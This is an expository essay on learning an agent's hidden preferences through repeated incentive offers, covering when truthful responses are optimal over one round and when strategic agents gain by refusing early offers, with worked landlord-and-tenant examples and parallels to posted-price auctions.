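# Truthful Responses to Incentive Offers over One Round and over Many

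## The game: offers, hidden preferences and responses

An incentive offer is a promise of payment in return for a change in behaviour. The party that makes the offer, the *principal*, bears a cost from what the other party, the *agent*, ordinarily does, and would rather pay the agent to choose differently. Usually the principal does not know how much payment the agent needs, so it risks offering too little, which the agent will refuse, or more than necessary. When the two deal with each other repeatedly, the principal can learn from the agent's answers and adjust its offers, but the agent may notice that refusing one offer leads to a better one later. When the principal can trust the agent's answers is a question studied in contract theory (the branch of economics that deals with incentives under private information), in the theory of sequential decisions, and in work on learning prices from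 buyers who know that the seller is learning.

*Incentive Decision Processes* (Reddi and Brunskill, 2012) starts with a landlord who pays her tenant's heating bill. Many US apartments include energy in the rent, which gives tenants little reason to conserve (Levinson and Niemann, 2004, *Energy use by apartment tenants when landlords pay for utilities*). A Georgia Tech account of Brewer's research on such apartments attributes 21% of their extra energy consumption to tenants turning up the heat and about 4% to tenants choosing larger apartments than they otherwise would.

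The landlord might offer the tenant some money each week to keep the thermostat at 20 degrees instead of 23. She could simply ask how much the tenant wants, but a tenant who would settle for 10 dollars loses nothing by saying 20. Turning down an actual offer means going without that week's money. It therefore makes sense to learn from responses to offers rather than from stated preferences, though the loss of one week's payment may not be enough to keep the tenant honest.

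### One alternate action and a list of payments

Reddi and Brunskill call their model an Incentive Decision Process. It can include any number of behaviours that the principal might pay for, but the version with one is enough to show the problem.

The game lasts for H rounds, a number called the *horizon*. In each round the agent chooses between a *default action*, which it takes when unpaid (23 degrees), and an *alternate action*, which the principal will pay it to take instead (20 degrees). The principal starts the round by picking one incentive from a fixed list of K amounts, δ₁ < δ₂ < … < δ_K, and offering it for the alternate action. The principal bears the alternate action's cost, c₁, plus the incentive if the agent accepts, and only the default action's cost, c₂, which is larger than c₁, if the agent refuses.

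Suppose heating costs the landlord 60 dollars a week at 23 degrees and 30 dollars at 20 degrees, and her list of offers is 5, 10, 15 and 20 dollars. Even if she pays the top offer, her total cost is 50 dollars, less than the 60 she bears now. Reddi and Brunskill assume in general that c₁ + δ_K < c₂, so the principal always prefers acceptance to refusal and only has to work out how little it can pay. They also assume that some incentive on the list is large enough for the agent to accept. *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (2023) makes a similar assumption, that the range of available incentives covers the range of the agent's expected rewards. Without such an assumption, the principal might have no offer that could change the agent's choice.

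The agent's *reservation gap*, r, is how much it loses, before payment, by taking the alternate action instead of the default. This gap stays the same from round to round. An agent that accepts an incentive δ therefore gains δ − r, and one that refuses gains nothing. The *threshold*, t, is the smallest incentive on the list that the agent prefers to accept. If three degrees of warmth are worth 12 dollars a week to the tenant, then r is 12 and t is 15. Reddi and Brunskill place the gap itself on the list, so that r and t coincide, but keeping them separate adds little complexity and allows for gaps that fall between two listed amounts. The agent knows r, while the principal knows neither number and starts with a *prior*, a probability for each possible threshold.

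Reddi and Brunskill are inconsistent about an offer that exactly equals the gap. They describe the agent as accepting only if the alternate action plus the incentive yields strictly more than the default, but when they discuss what the principal can infer, they say the agent accepts any incentive equal to or above t. Since their t equals the gap, the two statements disagree only about an offer of exactly t. The simplest repair is to let the agent accept at equality, so that it accepts a listed offer exactly when the offer is at least t.

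Other authors handle ties differently. Chen, Kung and colleagues (2011), in *Incentive Design for Adaptive Agents*, break them in favour of the action the principal wants, and note that their results hold under any other rule. Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games*, let the agent break ties arbitrarily and have the principal add 1/T to its offer in a game of T rounds, so that no tie arises. The choice is mostly harmless, but an agent at exact equality loses nothing by refusing, and under the strict rule its refusal would count as honest. It is therefore safer to reason about agents whose gap falls strictly between two listed amounts.

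### From responses to beliefs

A *truthful response* is to accept an offer if it is worth at least the reservation gap in that round, and to refuse it otherwise. Any other response is a *misreport*.

If the agent is truthful, each response rules out the possible thresholds on one side of the offer. Suppose the landlord's prior gives probability 0.1 to a threshold of 5 dollars, 0.4 to 10, 0.3 to 15 and 0.2 to 20, and she first offers 10. If the tenant accepts, the threshold is 5 or 10, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. If the tenant refuses, it is 15 or 20, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The remaining thresholds keep their prior proportions, so 0.3 to 0.2 becomes 0.6 to 0.4. If she offers 15 after the refusal and the tenant accepts, she knows the threshold is 15.

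After any number of offers, the surviving thresholds form an unbroken stretch of the list. The highest refused offer marks its lower end and the lowest accepted offer marks its upper end, and the rest of the history doesn't affect it. A list of four amounts has ten such stretches: four single amounts, three neighbouring pairs, two runs of three and the whole list. A list of K amounts has K(K + 1)/2 stretches, on the order of K².

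This small count is the main technical result for the case of one alternate action. A principal who cannot see the agent's threshold faces a partially observable Markov decision process, a sequential decision problem in which the decision-maker has only indirect evidence of the true state. Finding an optimal policy for such a problem can take doubly exponential time. An ordinary Markov decision process, in which the decision-maker sees the current state and knows the probability of moving from it to each other state, is much easier to solve. Reddi and Brunskill prove that the incentive problem reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are the belief intervals. Earlier work on problems with deterministic observations guaranteed only a reduction to (1 + K)^K states. For 20 incentives, that bound is about 3 × 10²⁶ states, compared with 210 belief intervals.

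The principal can then work backwards from the last round. Write V(h; i, j) for the lowest expected cost over h remaining rounds when the threshold lies somewhere from the i-th to the j-th amount on the list. For each offer k in that stretch, let q be the probability that the threshold is at most δ_k. Then, leaving out any discounting of the principal's own costs,

V(h; i, j) = min over k of { q · [c₁ + δ_k + V(h − 1; i, k)] + (1 − q) · [c₂ + V(h − 1; k + 1, j)] }.

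The first bracket covers acceptance and the second refusal. When k = j, acceptance is certain and the second bracket drops out. Offers outside the stretch can be ignored, because a truthful agent would certainly refuse a lower one and a higher one would overpay. With K² intervals, at most K offers in each and two possible successors, the computation takes time on the order of K³ for an infinite horizon, and min(H, K) times that for a finite one.

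With two weeks to go, the landlord's best first offer is 15 dollars, for an expected total cost of 94 dollars against 95 if she opens with 10. With three weeks to go, opening with 10 is better, at an expected 139 dollars against 139.50. The extra week gives her longer to profit from finding a tenant who will accept less, so she takes a larger risk of refusal at the start. Reddi and Brunskill found the same effect in simulations with three alternate actions and five incentives. A greedy principal, who minimised only the current round's expected cost, came close to the optimum over short horizons but did significantly worse over longer ones.

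Under the three-week policy, if the tenant accepts 10 dollars, the landlord keeps offering 10. If the tenant refuses, the landlord offers 15, and if the tenant refuses that too, she offers 20.

### Where the inference depends on honesty

Each time the landlord infers from a refusal that the threshold is higher, this calculation assumes a truthful response. Suppose the tenant whose gap is 12 dollars refuses the offer of 15. The landlord then wrongly assigns probability one to a threshold of 20, and no later response can correct this because the intervals only ever shrink. The binary search in Scheid and colleagues' algorithm, which narrows down the smallest sufficient incentive for each action, depends on the same assumption. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026) stress in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* that when the agent plans ahead, the principal has to learn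 from observations that the agent can influence, and cannot assume that they reveal the agent's private information truthfully.

Reddi and Brunskill secure truthfulness by assuming a *myopic agent*, one that maximises its payoff in the current round only. Chen and colleagues offer a helpful way to think about such an agent: it behaves as if the incentives came from outside and did not depend on anything it does. A *strategic agent* maximises its total payoff over all H rounds. It may care less about later rounds than about the present one, and the *agent's discount factor*, γ, is the weight it puts on a payoff one round later, between 0 and 1. If dₙ is the offer in round n, and xₙ is 1 when the agent accepts and 0 when it refuses, the strategic agent maximises the sum of γⁿ⁻¹ · xₙ · (dₙ − r) over the rounds from 1 to H. At γ = 0 only the first term survives and the agent is myopic. (Reddi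 and Brunskill use the letter γ too, but for the discount on the principal's costs.)

Reddi and Brunskill defend the assumption of myopia for agents who are unaware of their own preferences or in denial about them, such as people deciding how much to exercise, and for agents who cannot answer directly, such as a baby learning a new behaviour. The assumption seems reasonable in those cases, but it fits the landlord's tenant poorly, since an adult who gets a better offer each time he says no will probably notice the pattern. Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, observe that most work on learning contracts through repeated dealings assumes either a myopic agent or a new agent in every round. An agent who appears for only one round behaves like a myopic one, because he has no later offers to influence.

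Whether a strategic agent can gain by misreporting depends on how the principal chooses its offers. An *incentive policy* is the rule that maps past offers and responses to the next offer. It is a *reactive policy* if later offers depend on earlier responses, as in the landlord's three-week plan. Offering 15 dollars every week regardless of the responses is not reactive. A policy is *strategy-proof* if truthful responses are optimal for every type of agent, which here means every possible reservation gap. Reddi and Brunskill prove that the agent acts truthfully when H = 1, and give a two-round example in which it does better by misreporting.

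*Commitment* is the principal's ability to bind itself to a policy before play begins. It matters because an agent can only plan against a policy it has some idea of. It hardly matters with a myopic agent, and Reddi and Brunskill note that it makes no difference whether such an agent knows the principal's costs or its list of incentives. Work on strategic agents usually has the principal announce its policy first. For example, in *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions* (2018), the seller announces its pricing algorithm, both sides know the discount factors and the distribution of possible valuations, and only the buyer knows the actual valuation.

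### The same game with prices

As that example suggests, much of what economists and computer scientists know about strategic responses comes from studies of selling rather than paying. In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) study a seller of advertising space who posts a price to the same buyer each round. A truthful buyer in their model accepts if and only if the good is worth at least the price to them. A buyer who rejects early prices tends to see lower ones later.

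*Online Decision Making in Crowdsourcing Markets* (2013) describes posting prices to buyers with limited stock as a natural "dual" of posting payments to workers with a limited budget. The correspondence is exact for the game with one alternate action. Let D = c₂ − c₁ be the principal's saving, before payment, when the agent takes the alternate action. An offer of δ leaves the principal with D − δ of that saving, which corresponds to the price.

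| Paying for a change | Selling a good |
|---|---|
| Incentive δ | Price p = D − δ |
| Reservation gap r | Buyer's value v = D − r |
| Agent accepts when δ ≥ r | Buyer accepts when p ≤ v |
| Agent gains δ − r | Buyer gains v − p, the same amount |
| Principal saves D − δ | Seller earns p, the same amount |
| Higher incentive after a refusal | Lower price after a refusal |

With D = 30, the tenant whose gap is 12 becomes a buyer with a value of 18. The 10-dollar offer becomes a price of 20, which he refuses. The 15-dollar offer becomes a price of 15, which he accepts.

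Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, say that a buyer lies when she rejects a price below her value. In the incentive setting, this corresponds to refusing an incentive above the reservation gap. They call a pricing algorithm consistent if it raises the price only after an acceptance and lowers it only after a rejection. Such algorithms mirror the policies that Reddi and Brunskill identify as vulnerable, which raise the incentive after a refusal and lower it after an acceptance. The pricing papers mostly let the seller choose any price between 0 and 1, whereas the principal has a fixed list. Even so, a result about how slowly a seller should lower its prices is also a result about how slowly a principal should raise its incentives.

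## Checking a single round

Suppose the landlord makes one offer, for one week, and the tenant knows there will be no other. Reddi and Brunskill state as a theorem that the agent acts truthfully in this case, and justify it in one sentence by saying that a truthful response always maximises the agent's immediate reward. The full proof is only slightly longer, and writing it out makes it easier to see when it fails.

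### The proof

Let the offer be δ and the agent's reservation gap r. Accepting is worth δ − r to the agent and refusing is worth nothing, so the best response depends only on whether δ − r is above or below zero. For an offer of 15 dollars, three tenants would compare their options like this:

| Reservation gap | Gain from accepting | Gain from refusing | Truthful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 0 | Accept |
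| 15 | 0 | 0 | Accept (a tie) |
| 18 | −3 | 0 | Refuse |

The agent does better by accepting if r is below δ, better by refusing if r is above δ, and equally well either way if the two are equal. The truthful response is therefore optimal for every type of agent, and a misreport lowers the agent's payoff by the distance between δ and r.

The principal's prior, costs and list of incentives don't affect this comparison. The tenant doesn't need to know why the landlord chose 15 dollars, and his best response stays the same even if the landlord's beliefs about him are completely wrong. Economists call such a response a dominant strategy. *Combinatorial Auctions via Posted Prices* (2014) describes posted-price mechanisms, in which buyers choose what they want at prices fixed in advance, as "trivially" truthful in this sense. The same rule applies when buying from people. In *Deterministic Budget-Feasible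 Clock Auctions* (2021), a seller who receives a take-it-or-leave-it price accepts if it at least covers her cost.

The result extends to a myopic agent over any number of rounds. In round n, the agent cannot change its earlier earnings and gives no weight to later ones. Its choice depends only on the current gain, which is dₙ − r if it accepts and zero if it refuses, so the one-round proof applies to each round separately. The proof also applies to a strategic agent in the final round, since there are no later offers to influence.

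### Asking instead of offering

The proof treats δ as fixed while the agent compares its options, but δ is not fixed if the agent's answer can change the payment.

Suppose the landlord asks the tenant how much he needs this week and pays whatever he names, up to 20 dollars. If the tenant's gap is 12, naming a sum s gains him s − 12. The honest answer gains him nothing, and an answer of 20 gains him 8. A tenant with a gap of 6 or 18 would also say 20, so the landlord pays the maximum and learns nothing about the gap.

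Even when the limit is hidden, the tenant can gain by overstating his gap. Suppose he thinks the most she would pay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 dollars, and that she will walk away if he names more than that. If he names s dollars, his expected gain is (s − 12)(30 − s)/30, which is largest at s = 21, so he overstates his gap by 9 dollars.

An offer that the landlord is willing to raise after a refusal has the same problem. If the tenant knows that refusing 15 dollars will get him an offer of 20 the same evening, he gains 8 dollars by refusing first, compared with 3 by accepting the 15. The landlord has to set the offer before he responds and not change it afterward.

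This restriction also applies to more elaborate forms of questioning. *Bilateral Trade with Correlated Values* (2023) notes that any mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy for a buyer must amount to a take-it-or-leave-it price that doesn't depend on the buyer's report.

Asking costs the landlord 50 dollars for the week, 30 for heating and 20 for the tenant. Under her earlier prior, the best single offer is 15 dollars, with an expected cost of 48. If she knew the threshold, her expected cost would be 43. An offer is therefore cheaper than asking here, but it only gets her a yes or a no, so she might want to plan a sequence of offers.

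### Other ways the proof can fail

The payment also has to be certain. Suppose the landlord replaces the 15 dollars with a coin toss for 30 dollars or nothing. The average payment is still 15 dollars, but a tenant who dislikes risk may value the coin toss at less than 12 dollars and turn it down. For example, if his satisfaction rises with the square root of the money he receives, the coin toss is worth only 7.50 dollars to him. A landlord who treats his refusal as a refusal of 15 dollars will overestimate his threshold. *Constrained preference elicitation* (2021) gives a similar example of a very risk-averse person who lies because the false report earns a sure payment and the true one earns a lottery. To prevent this, the paper requires that honesty give at least as good a chance as any lie of reaching every level of payment.

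A refusal must also have real consequences. Someone who says no to a hypothetical 15 dollars gives up nothing, so the proof does not show that honesty is in his interest. *Truth in Consequentiality* (Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau, 2012) reports a field experiment using yes-or-no questions about public goods, with treatments ranging from financially binding decisions to ones with no direct financial consequences. The results suggest that people can answer truthfully without a binding payment if they see more than a weak chance that their answers will influence policy.

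So far we have assumed that the agent knows its own gap, but it can misjudge it. A tenant who has never lived at 20 degrees might think he would need 18 dollars a week to make up for the discomfort, when 12 would be enough. He honestly refuses 15 dollars, and the landlord concludes that his threshold is 20 dollars. Once she pays him that amount, he will find that he minds the cooler flat less than he expected, but she will already have ruled out the lower offers. Myopia alone doesn't prevent this error. The agent in *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* (2017) ignores the future but still acts on estimates of its rewards, which can be wrong.

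Finally, the agent must have nothing to gain later from a misreport now. The simplest way to guarantee this is to make later offers independent of its response. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (2025) uses this reasoning to show that a buyer responds honestly to a price once his actions no longer affect future prices. Later offers can sometimes depend on the response without encouraging misreports. The paper also finds that a buyer responds honestly in a case where rejecting a low price leads the seller to offer only a higher price from then on, since he gains nothing by refusing a good offer if only worse ones can follow.

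### Planning with honest responses

If the landlord can trust the responses, she can plan her offers with the backward recursion over belief intervals. Reddi and Brunskill's algorithm starts from the full list of incentives with all H rounds remaining, calls itself to find any continuation cost it hasn't yet computed, and stops when no rounds remain.

The algorithm stores each solution because different histories can lead to the same interval. If the tenant refuses 5 dollars and accepts 15, in either order, the threshold is 10 or 15. If the number of weeks left is also the same, the landlord needs to solve that case only once.

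The algorithm treats the top incentive in an interval differently, because a truthful agent is certain to accept it and the principal learns nothing by offering it. The algorithm records the cost of offering it in all the remaining rounds and compares that with the cost of trying a lower incentive. This shortcut relies on another of Reddi and Brunskill's theorems, that some optimal policy puts all the experiments first. The reason is that offers can be reordered. If the landlord intends to pay 15 dollars this week and try 10 next week, she might as well try 10 now and have an extra week to use the answer.

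The published pseudocode leaves out c₁, the principal's own cost when the agent takes the alternate action, apparently by mistake, since the model in the text includes it. In the landlord's case, this makes each refusal look 30 dollars more expensive than it is. Following the printed version over three weeks, she would first offer 15 dollars and never try 10, at an expected cost of 140 dollars instead of the optimal 139. Replacing δ with c₁ + δ wherever the agent accepts fixes the error.

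It is useful to compare the optimal plan with two simpler ones. A greedy landlord opens with 15 dollars and, if the tenant accepts, keeps paying 15, because trying 10 always looks worse for the current week. A landlord who diagnoses first finds the exact threshold by binary search, opening with 10 and then offering 5 or 15, and only then settles on an offer. Their expected total costs in dollars are:

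| Weeks | Optimal | Greedy | Diagnose, then act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 | 50 |
| 2 | 94 | 94 | 103 |
| 3 | 139 | 140 | 146 |
| 10 | 443.50 | 462 | 447 |
| 20 | 877 | 922 | 877 |

The greedy landlord does as well as possible over one or two weeks, because she has little time to use anything she might learn. Over twenty weeks, she loses 45 dollars by never finding out whether the tenant would take less than 15. Diagnosing first is wasteful over a short period, because a refusal may cost more than she can recover in the time left, but it is the optimal plan over twenty weeks.

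### The simulations with three alternate actions

In their simulations, Reddi and Brunskill set the principal's cost at 2 for the default action and at 1/3, 2/3 and 1 for the alternatives, with incentives from 0.2 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Actions that cost the principal less were less pleasant for the agent and needed at least as large an incentive. For each run, they drew the agent's hidden thresholds at random from the principal's prior, which was uniform over the combinations that respected this ordering. They averaged the total cost over 1,000 runs and repeated this ten times to measure the variation.

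With several actions, the number of belief states can grow as K²ᴺ, where N is the number of alternate actions. For K = 5 and N = 3, there are 15,625 states. Reddi and Brunskill therefore also tested a sequential policy, which finds the threshold for the action that is cheapest for the principal before making any offer for the next cheapest. It can stop at any point and keep the best combination found so far. Under this policy, the number of states grows on the order of N²K³, which is 1,125 here.

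The sequential policy's expected total cost exceeds the optimum by at most the sum of (δₖ − δ₁) over all the incentives, plus N times the difference in cost between the default action and the cheapest alternative. The proof uses a principal who starts with the highest incentive for the cheapest action, lowers it until the agent refuses, and then moves on to the next action at a lower incentive. This principal is refused at most N times and overpays at each incentive at most once, and the best sequential policy does at least as well. With the simulation's numbers, the bound is 2 + 5 = 7, regardless of the horizon.

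In practice the sequential policy did much better than this bound. With three alternate actions and five incentives, its cost was statistically indistinguishable from the optimum at every horizon tested, up to 20 rounds. With five actions and three incentives, its cost sometimes differed from the optimum but was still very close. The greedy policy fell behind as the horizon grew, as it does in the landlord's case. The diagnose-then-act policy did poorly over short horizons, because finding the threshold for every action could take longer than the whole game, but it improved as the horizon grew. Reddi and Brunskill expect it to approach the optimum over very long horizons.

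All the simulated agents were truthful. The results show how much a principal can save by learning from honest responses, but not how these policies perform when an agent plans ahead.

### Learning a myopic agent's rewards without a prior

The landlord's plan requires her to assign a probability to each threshold before she starts. Dogan, Shen and Aswani's *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* does not require these probabilities. Their agent chooses among several actions and knows its expected reward from each. The principal can offer a payment for each action, but sees only which one the agent chooses.

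From each choice, the principal learns that the chosen action's reward plus its payment was at least as large as the total for any other action. The principal's estimate is any set of rewards consistent with all the choices so far. With two actions, this means the reservation gap lies in an interval. The principal can learn only the differences between rewards, since adding the same amount to all of them would not change any choice, but these differences are all it needs to set the payments.

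To narrow the estimate, the principal sometimes draws its payments at random. If the estimate is wrong by more than β, a random offer exposes the error with probability at least αβ², where α is a positive constant, so large errors disappear much faster than small ones. Once t exceeds a chosen number m, the principal makes a random offer in round t with probability m/t, so these offers become rarer over time. In other rounds it picks the action that looks most profitable and pays the estimated minimum for it, plus a safety margin that shrinks as evidence accumulates.

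Dogan and her co-authors measure the result by *regret*, the principal's total shortfall compared with one who knew all the expected rewards from the start. Over T rounds, regret grows at most on the order of √(T log T), so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. They also simulated paying patients to take statins, with four levels of adherence and weekly offers for 2,100 weeks. Lengthening the initial period of random offers from 13 to 19 weeks reduced regret by about 71%, but extending it to 26 weeks increased regret slightly.

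Scheid and colleagues criticise the guarantee for worsening exponentially as the number of actions grows. Their alternative, a binary search, needs about log₂ T rounds for each action. With T = 2,100 rounds and four actions, the search takes 48 rounds in total, after which the principal knows the minimum payment for each action to within about 1/T. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) also alternates probing with payments based on the current estimate, and proves that the estimate converges to the agent's true type.

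A principal can still learn from an agent that is discovering its own rewards, but more slowly. Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in the companion paper *When the Agent Learns Too*, let the agent experiment and require only a limit on how often it fails to choose its truly best action. Their regret bound grows roughly as T^(11/12) over T rounds, according to Liu and Ratliff (2024), who reduce it to about √T for the same kind of agent in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound over 10,000 rounds falls from about 4,600 to 100. For an agent that acts on its running estimates and also experiments, Liu and Ratliff's bound grows as T^(2/3), or about 460 over the same period.

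*Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* gives an example of a different problem, deliberate pretence. Three actions are worth 0, 4 and 3 to the agent, and 1, 8 and 2 to the principal. Both prefer the second action, so the principal need not pay anything. But if the agent behaves as though the third action were worth 9.5, the principal will pay 5.5 to bring it back to the second, and the agent's total rises from 4 to 9.5. To keep up the pretence, the agent has to take the third action whenever the principal offers nothing, and so earn 3 in that round instead of 4. A myopic agent would never do this, but an agent that values later payments might.

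## Building a two-round counterexample

When a second round follows, the agent's answer to the first offer can change the next one, so the one-round proof no longer applies. Reddi and Brunskill call a policy "simple" if it offers more after a refusal and less after an acceptance, as many of theirs do. The agent responds truthfully when there is only one round (H = 1), but their Theorem 8.3 states that a simple policy is not strategy-proof for arbitrary horizons.

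One type of agent who gains by misreporting is enough to prove this. Reddi and Brunskill give their two-round example in an appendix. The example below is different, with numbers small enough to check by hand.

### A heater and two kinds of tenant

Suppose a landlord pays to run an electric heater in her tenant's spare room. It costs her 10 dollars a week if he leaves it on, which is the default action, and nothing if he switches it off. She can offer him 2, 5 or 6 dollars a week to switch it off. She thinks he is equally likely to be someone who hardly uses the room, with a reservation gap of 0.50, or someone who works there every day, with a gap of 5.50. Their thresholds are 2 and 6. The arrangement lasts for two weeks, and neither of them discounts the second week.

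If the tenant is truthful, the landlord's costs in dollars depend on her opening offer as follows:

| First offer | Second offer | Cost, low gap | Cost, high gap | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 if he accepted, 6 if he refused | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| 5 | 2 if he accepted, 6 if he refused | 7 | 16 | 11.50 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

If she opens with 6 and then tries 2, the expected cost is also 12. Her best plan is to open with 2, which separates the two kinds of tenant at the lowest price. This plan is the cheapest whenever the probability of a low gap is above one third, so the odds don't have to be even.

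Now suppose the low-gap tenant knows the plan. If he accepts 2 dollars in both weeks, he gains 1.50 each time, or 3 in total. If he refuses the first offer, he gains nothing that week, but the landlord then offers him 6 and he gains 5.50, so he does better by refusing an offer he would gain from.

The high-gap tenant has no reason to misreport. If he responds truthfully, he refuses 2 and accepts 6, for a gain of 0.50. If he accepted the first offer, he would lose 3.50 and be offered 2 again. More generally, under a simple policy with two rounds, an agent who dislikes the first offer can't gain by accepting it, because the next offer will be no better. The only misreport that could benefit an agent is therefore refusing a first offer he likes.

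When the low-gap tenant refuses in the first week, the landlord pays 10 dollars for the heater that week and 6 to the tenant in the second, for a total of 16. The high-gap tenant also costs her 16, so her expected cost rises from 10 to 16. She would have paid 12 by offering 6 in both weeks and learning nothing.

Most of this loss is wasted rather than transferred to the tenant. Against a low-gap tenant, her cost rises by 12 dollars, from 4 to 16, while his gain rises by only 2.50. The other 9.50 is lost because a week of heating cost her 10 dollars and was worth only 0.50 to him.

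People do something similar outside the model. Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, cite evidence that some people worked less to qualify for a subsidy meant for the under-employed. *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024) describes the same risk in repeated contracts, where an agent may underperform when the pay is low so that the principal will raise it.

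The example may not seem to fit Theorem 8.3, because the landlord's lowest amount is 2 and so her offer never falls after an acceptance. Her list also leaves out the reservation gap, which Reddi and Brunskill include. The second row of the table deals with both points. There she opens with 5, drops to 2 after an acceptance and rises to 6 after a refusal, and the tenant's gap is exactly 2. Accepting first gains him 3 dollars in the first week and nothing in the second, while refusing first gains him 4 in the second. By refusing, he gives up a strictly positive gain in the first week, so the result doesn't depend on how he breaks ties.

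The theorem still allows a simple policy to succeed with some agents. A tenant with a gap of 0.50 would answer that same policy truthfully, because he would lose too much by refusing 5 dollars.

### The two-round test

Let d be the first offer, and let d_A and d_R be the second offers after an acceptance and after a refusal. Take an agent who likes the first offer and would accept either of the second ones. Responding truthfully is worth

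(d − r) + γ(d_A − r),

and refusing first is worth

γ(d_R − r).

The agent collects a second payment in both cases and gives up r for it in both cases, so the γr terms cancel. Truthful responses are optimal for this agent exactly when

d − r ≥ γ(d_R − d_A).

The left side is what the agent loses in the first round by refusing. The right side is how much refusing improves the second offer, weighted by how much the agent cares about the second round. For the low-gap tenant the condition is 1.50 ≥ 4γ, so he responds truthfully if γ is at most 0.375 and misreports at γ = 1. If the agent would turn down one of the second offers, that offer is worth zero, and the right side becomes γ[max(d_R − r, 0) − max(d_A − r, 0)].

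The principal's costs and prior don't appear in the test. They matter only because they determine which policy the principal chooses.

We can apply this to the landlord from the earlier sections, who offers 5, 10, 15 or 20 dollars for a cooler flat. Her best two-week plan against a truthful tenant is to open with 15, stay at 15 if he accepts and go up to 20 if he refuses. Without discounting, four tenants would fare as follows, in dollars:

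| Reservation gap | Accept first | Refuse first | Best response to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 17 | Accept |
| 7 | 16 | 13 | Accept |
| 12 | 6 | 8 | Refuse (a misreport) |
| 18 | −3 | 2 | Refuse |

Refusing improves the second offer by 5 dollars, so only a tenant who would gain less than 5 dollars from the first offer benefits from refusing it. These are the tenants with gaps between 10 and 15, who all have a threshold of 15. Under her prior they make up 30% of tenants, and their misreports raise her expected cost from 94 dollars to 100. This increase is proportionally much smaller than in the heater example, partly because half of her possible tenants would lose more than they would gain by refusing.

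As the table suggests, the agents most likely to misreport are those who barely like the first offer. In the heater example, with an opening offer of 2, a tenant with gap r stays truthful only up to a γ of (2 − r)/4. This limit is 0.5 for a gap of zero, 0.375 for a gap of 0.50 and 0.125 for a gap of 1.50, and it approaches zero as the gap approaches 2. If the gap could be any number, then for every γ above zero some tenant would gain by refusing, so the policy would be strategy-proof only if tenants were completely myopic.

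Dahleh, Horel and Niazi (2024), in *Mitigating Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Contracts with Non-Myopic Agents*, find a similar split between continuous and discrete types. Their agent chooses how much effort to make, and its effort in the first stage can affect its rate of pay in the second. If the agent's type can be any positive number, they prove that only a second-stage rate that ignores the first stage induces truthful play. (The accept-or-refuse game is slightly more forgiving, since the landlord could cut her offer after a refusal without tempting anyone to refuse, although a truthful tenant would certainly reject the lower offer too.)

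With only two types, the second-stage rate can depend on the first stage, as long as a type would lose at least as much as it gained by pretending to be the other. Suppose effort a costs the first type a²/2 and the second a², and the first stage pays 2 per unit. Their honest efforts are then 2 and 1. The second type would lose 1 in that stage by making an effort of 2 to pass for the first. If its own second-stage rate is 2, the principal can pay the first type up to about 2.83 per unit in the second stage before pretending becomes worthwhile.

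The test also applies to prices, with the signs reversed. A buyer with value v facing a price p accepts truthfully if v − p is at least γ times the difference between the later price after an acceptance and the later price after a rejection. If a seller uses binary search between 0 and 1, the first price is 0.50, and the next is 0.75 if the buyer accepts or 0.25 if she rejects. A buyer whose value is 0.90 gives up 0.40 by rejecting the first price but lowers the next price by 0.50, so she misreports if γ is above 0.8. Mohri and Muñoz Medina call binary search "too aggressive" for this reason, and note that a single lie can bring the price below half the buyer's value. They also give the general condition behind the two-round test, which is that the buyer rejects a price exactly when her surplus from accepting now, plus the best she can earn afterwards, is less than the best she can earn after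 rejecting.

### What the agent has to know

For his calculation, the low-gap tenant needs to know that refusing 2 will bring an offer of 6, but not what the heater costs the landlord or what she believes about him. If she has announced her policy, as principals usually do in this literature, he already knows that the 6 will follow. Mohri and Muñoz Medina say that announcing the algorithm also matches practice on advertising exchanges.

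Even if the landlord keeps her plan to herself, the tenant may be able to work it out by repeating her calculation, if he knows her costs, her list of offers and her prior. Dogan and colleagues likewise suggest that an agent would need to know the principal's rewards to mislead it and demand extra payment. In the heater example, a tenant who knows that the heater costs the landlord 10 dollars can infer that she would rather pay 6 than be refused again.

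Refusing can pay even if he isn't certain it will raise the next offer. Suppose he thinks a refusal will bring an offer of 6 with probability p, and otherwise another offer of 2. Refusing costs him 1.50 now and adds 4p to what he expects next week, so it pays if p is above 0.375. If he thinks the offers will end whenever a refusal doesn't bring the 6, p has to be above about 0.55.

The tenant also needs to expect a second week. If he might move out before then, the probability that he stays has the same effect as a discount factor. A tenant who doesn't otherwise discount the second week will accept the first offer if he thinks his chance of staying is at most 37.5%.

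Finally, he has to realise that the landlord is learning from him. Suppose he hears that the payment will rise to 6 dollars next week, but thinks this is a winter rate that every tenant will get. He would then accept 2 dollars now and expect 6 later, for a total gain of 7. The rise gives him a reason to refuse now only if he believes that refusing causes it.

Araldo and colleagues argue that earlier work overstates the danger because it assumes the agent can convince the principal too easily. In their model, a regulator pays people to make sustainable choices and infers each person's profile from past choices, which are partly random. An agent that needs little payment can imitate one that needs more, but it has to keep making choices it dislikes while the regulator gradually changes its estimate. They express the agent's advantage as the gain from manipulation minus its cost. In the heater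 example, the gain is $4 and the cost is $1.50.

In their simulations, calibrated on travel choices in London, manipulation lost more than it gained. It was worthwhile when the regulator accepted the imitated profile immediately. The heater example is close to this second case, because one refusal takes the landlord from even odds to certainty. If a refusal led her to raise the offer less than 37.5% of the time, the tenant would accept 2.

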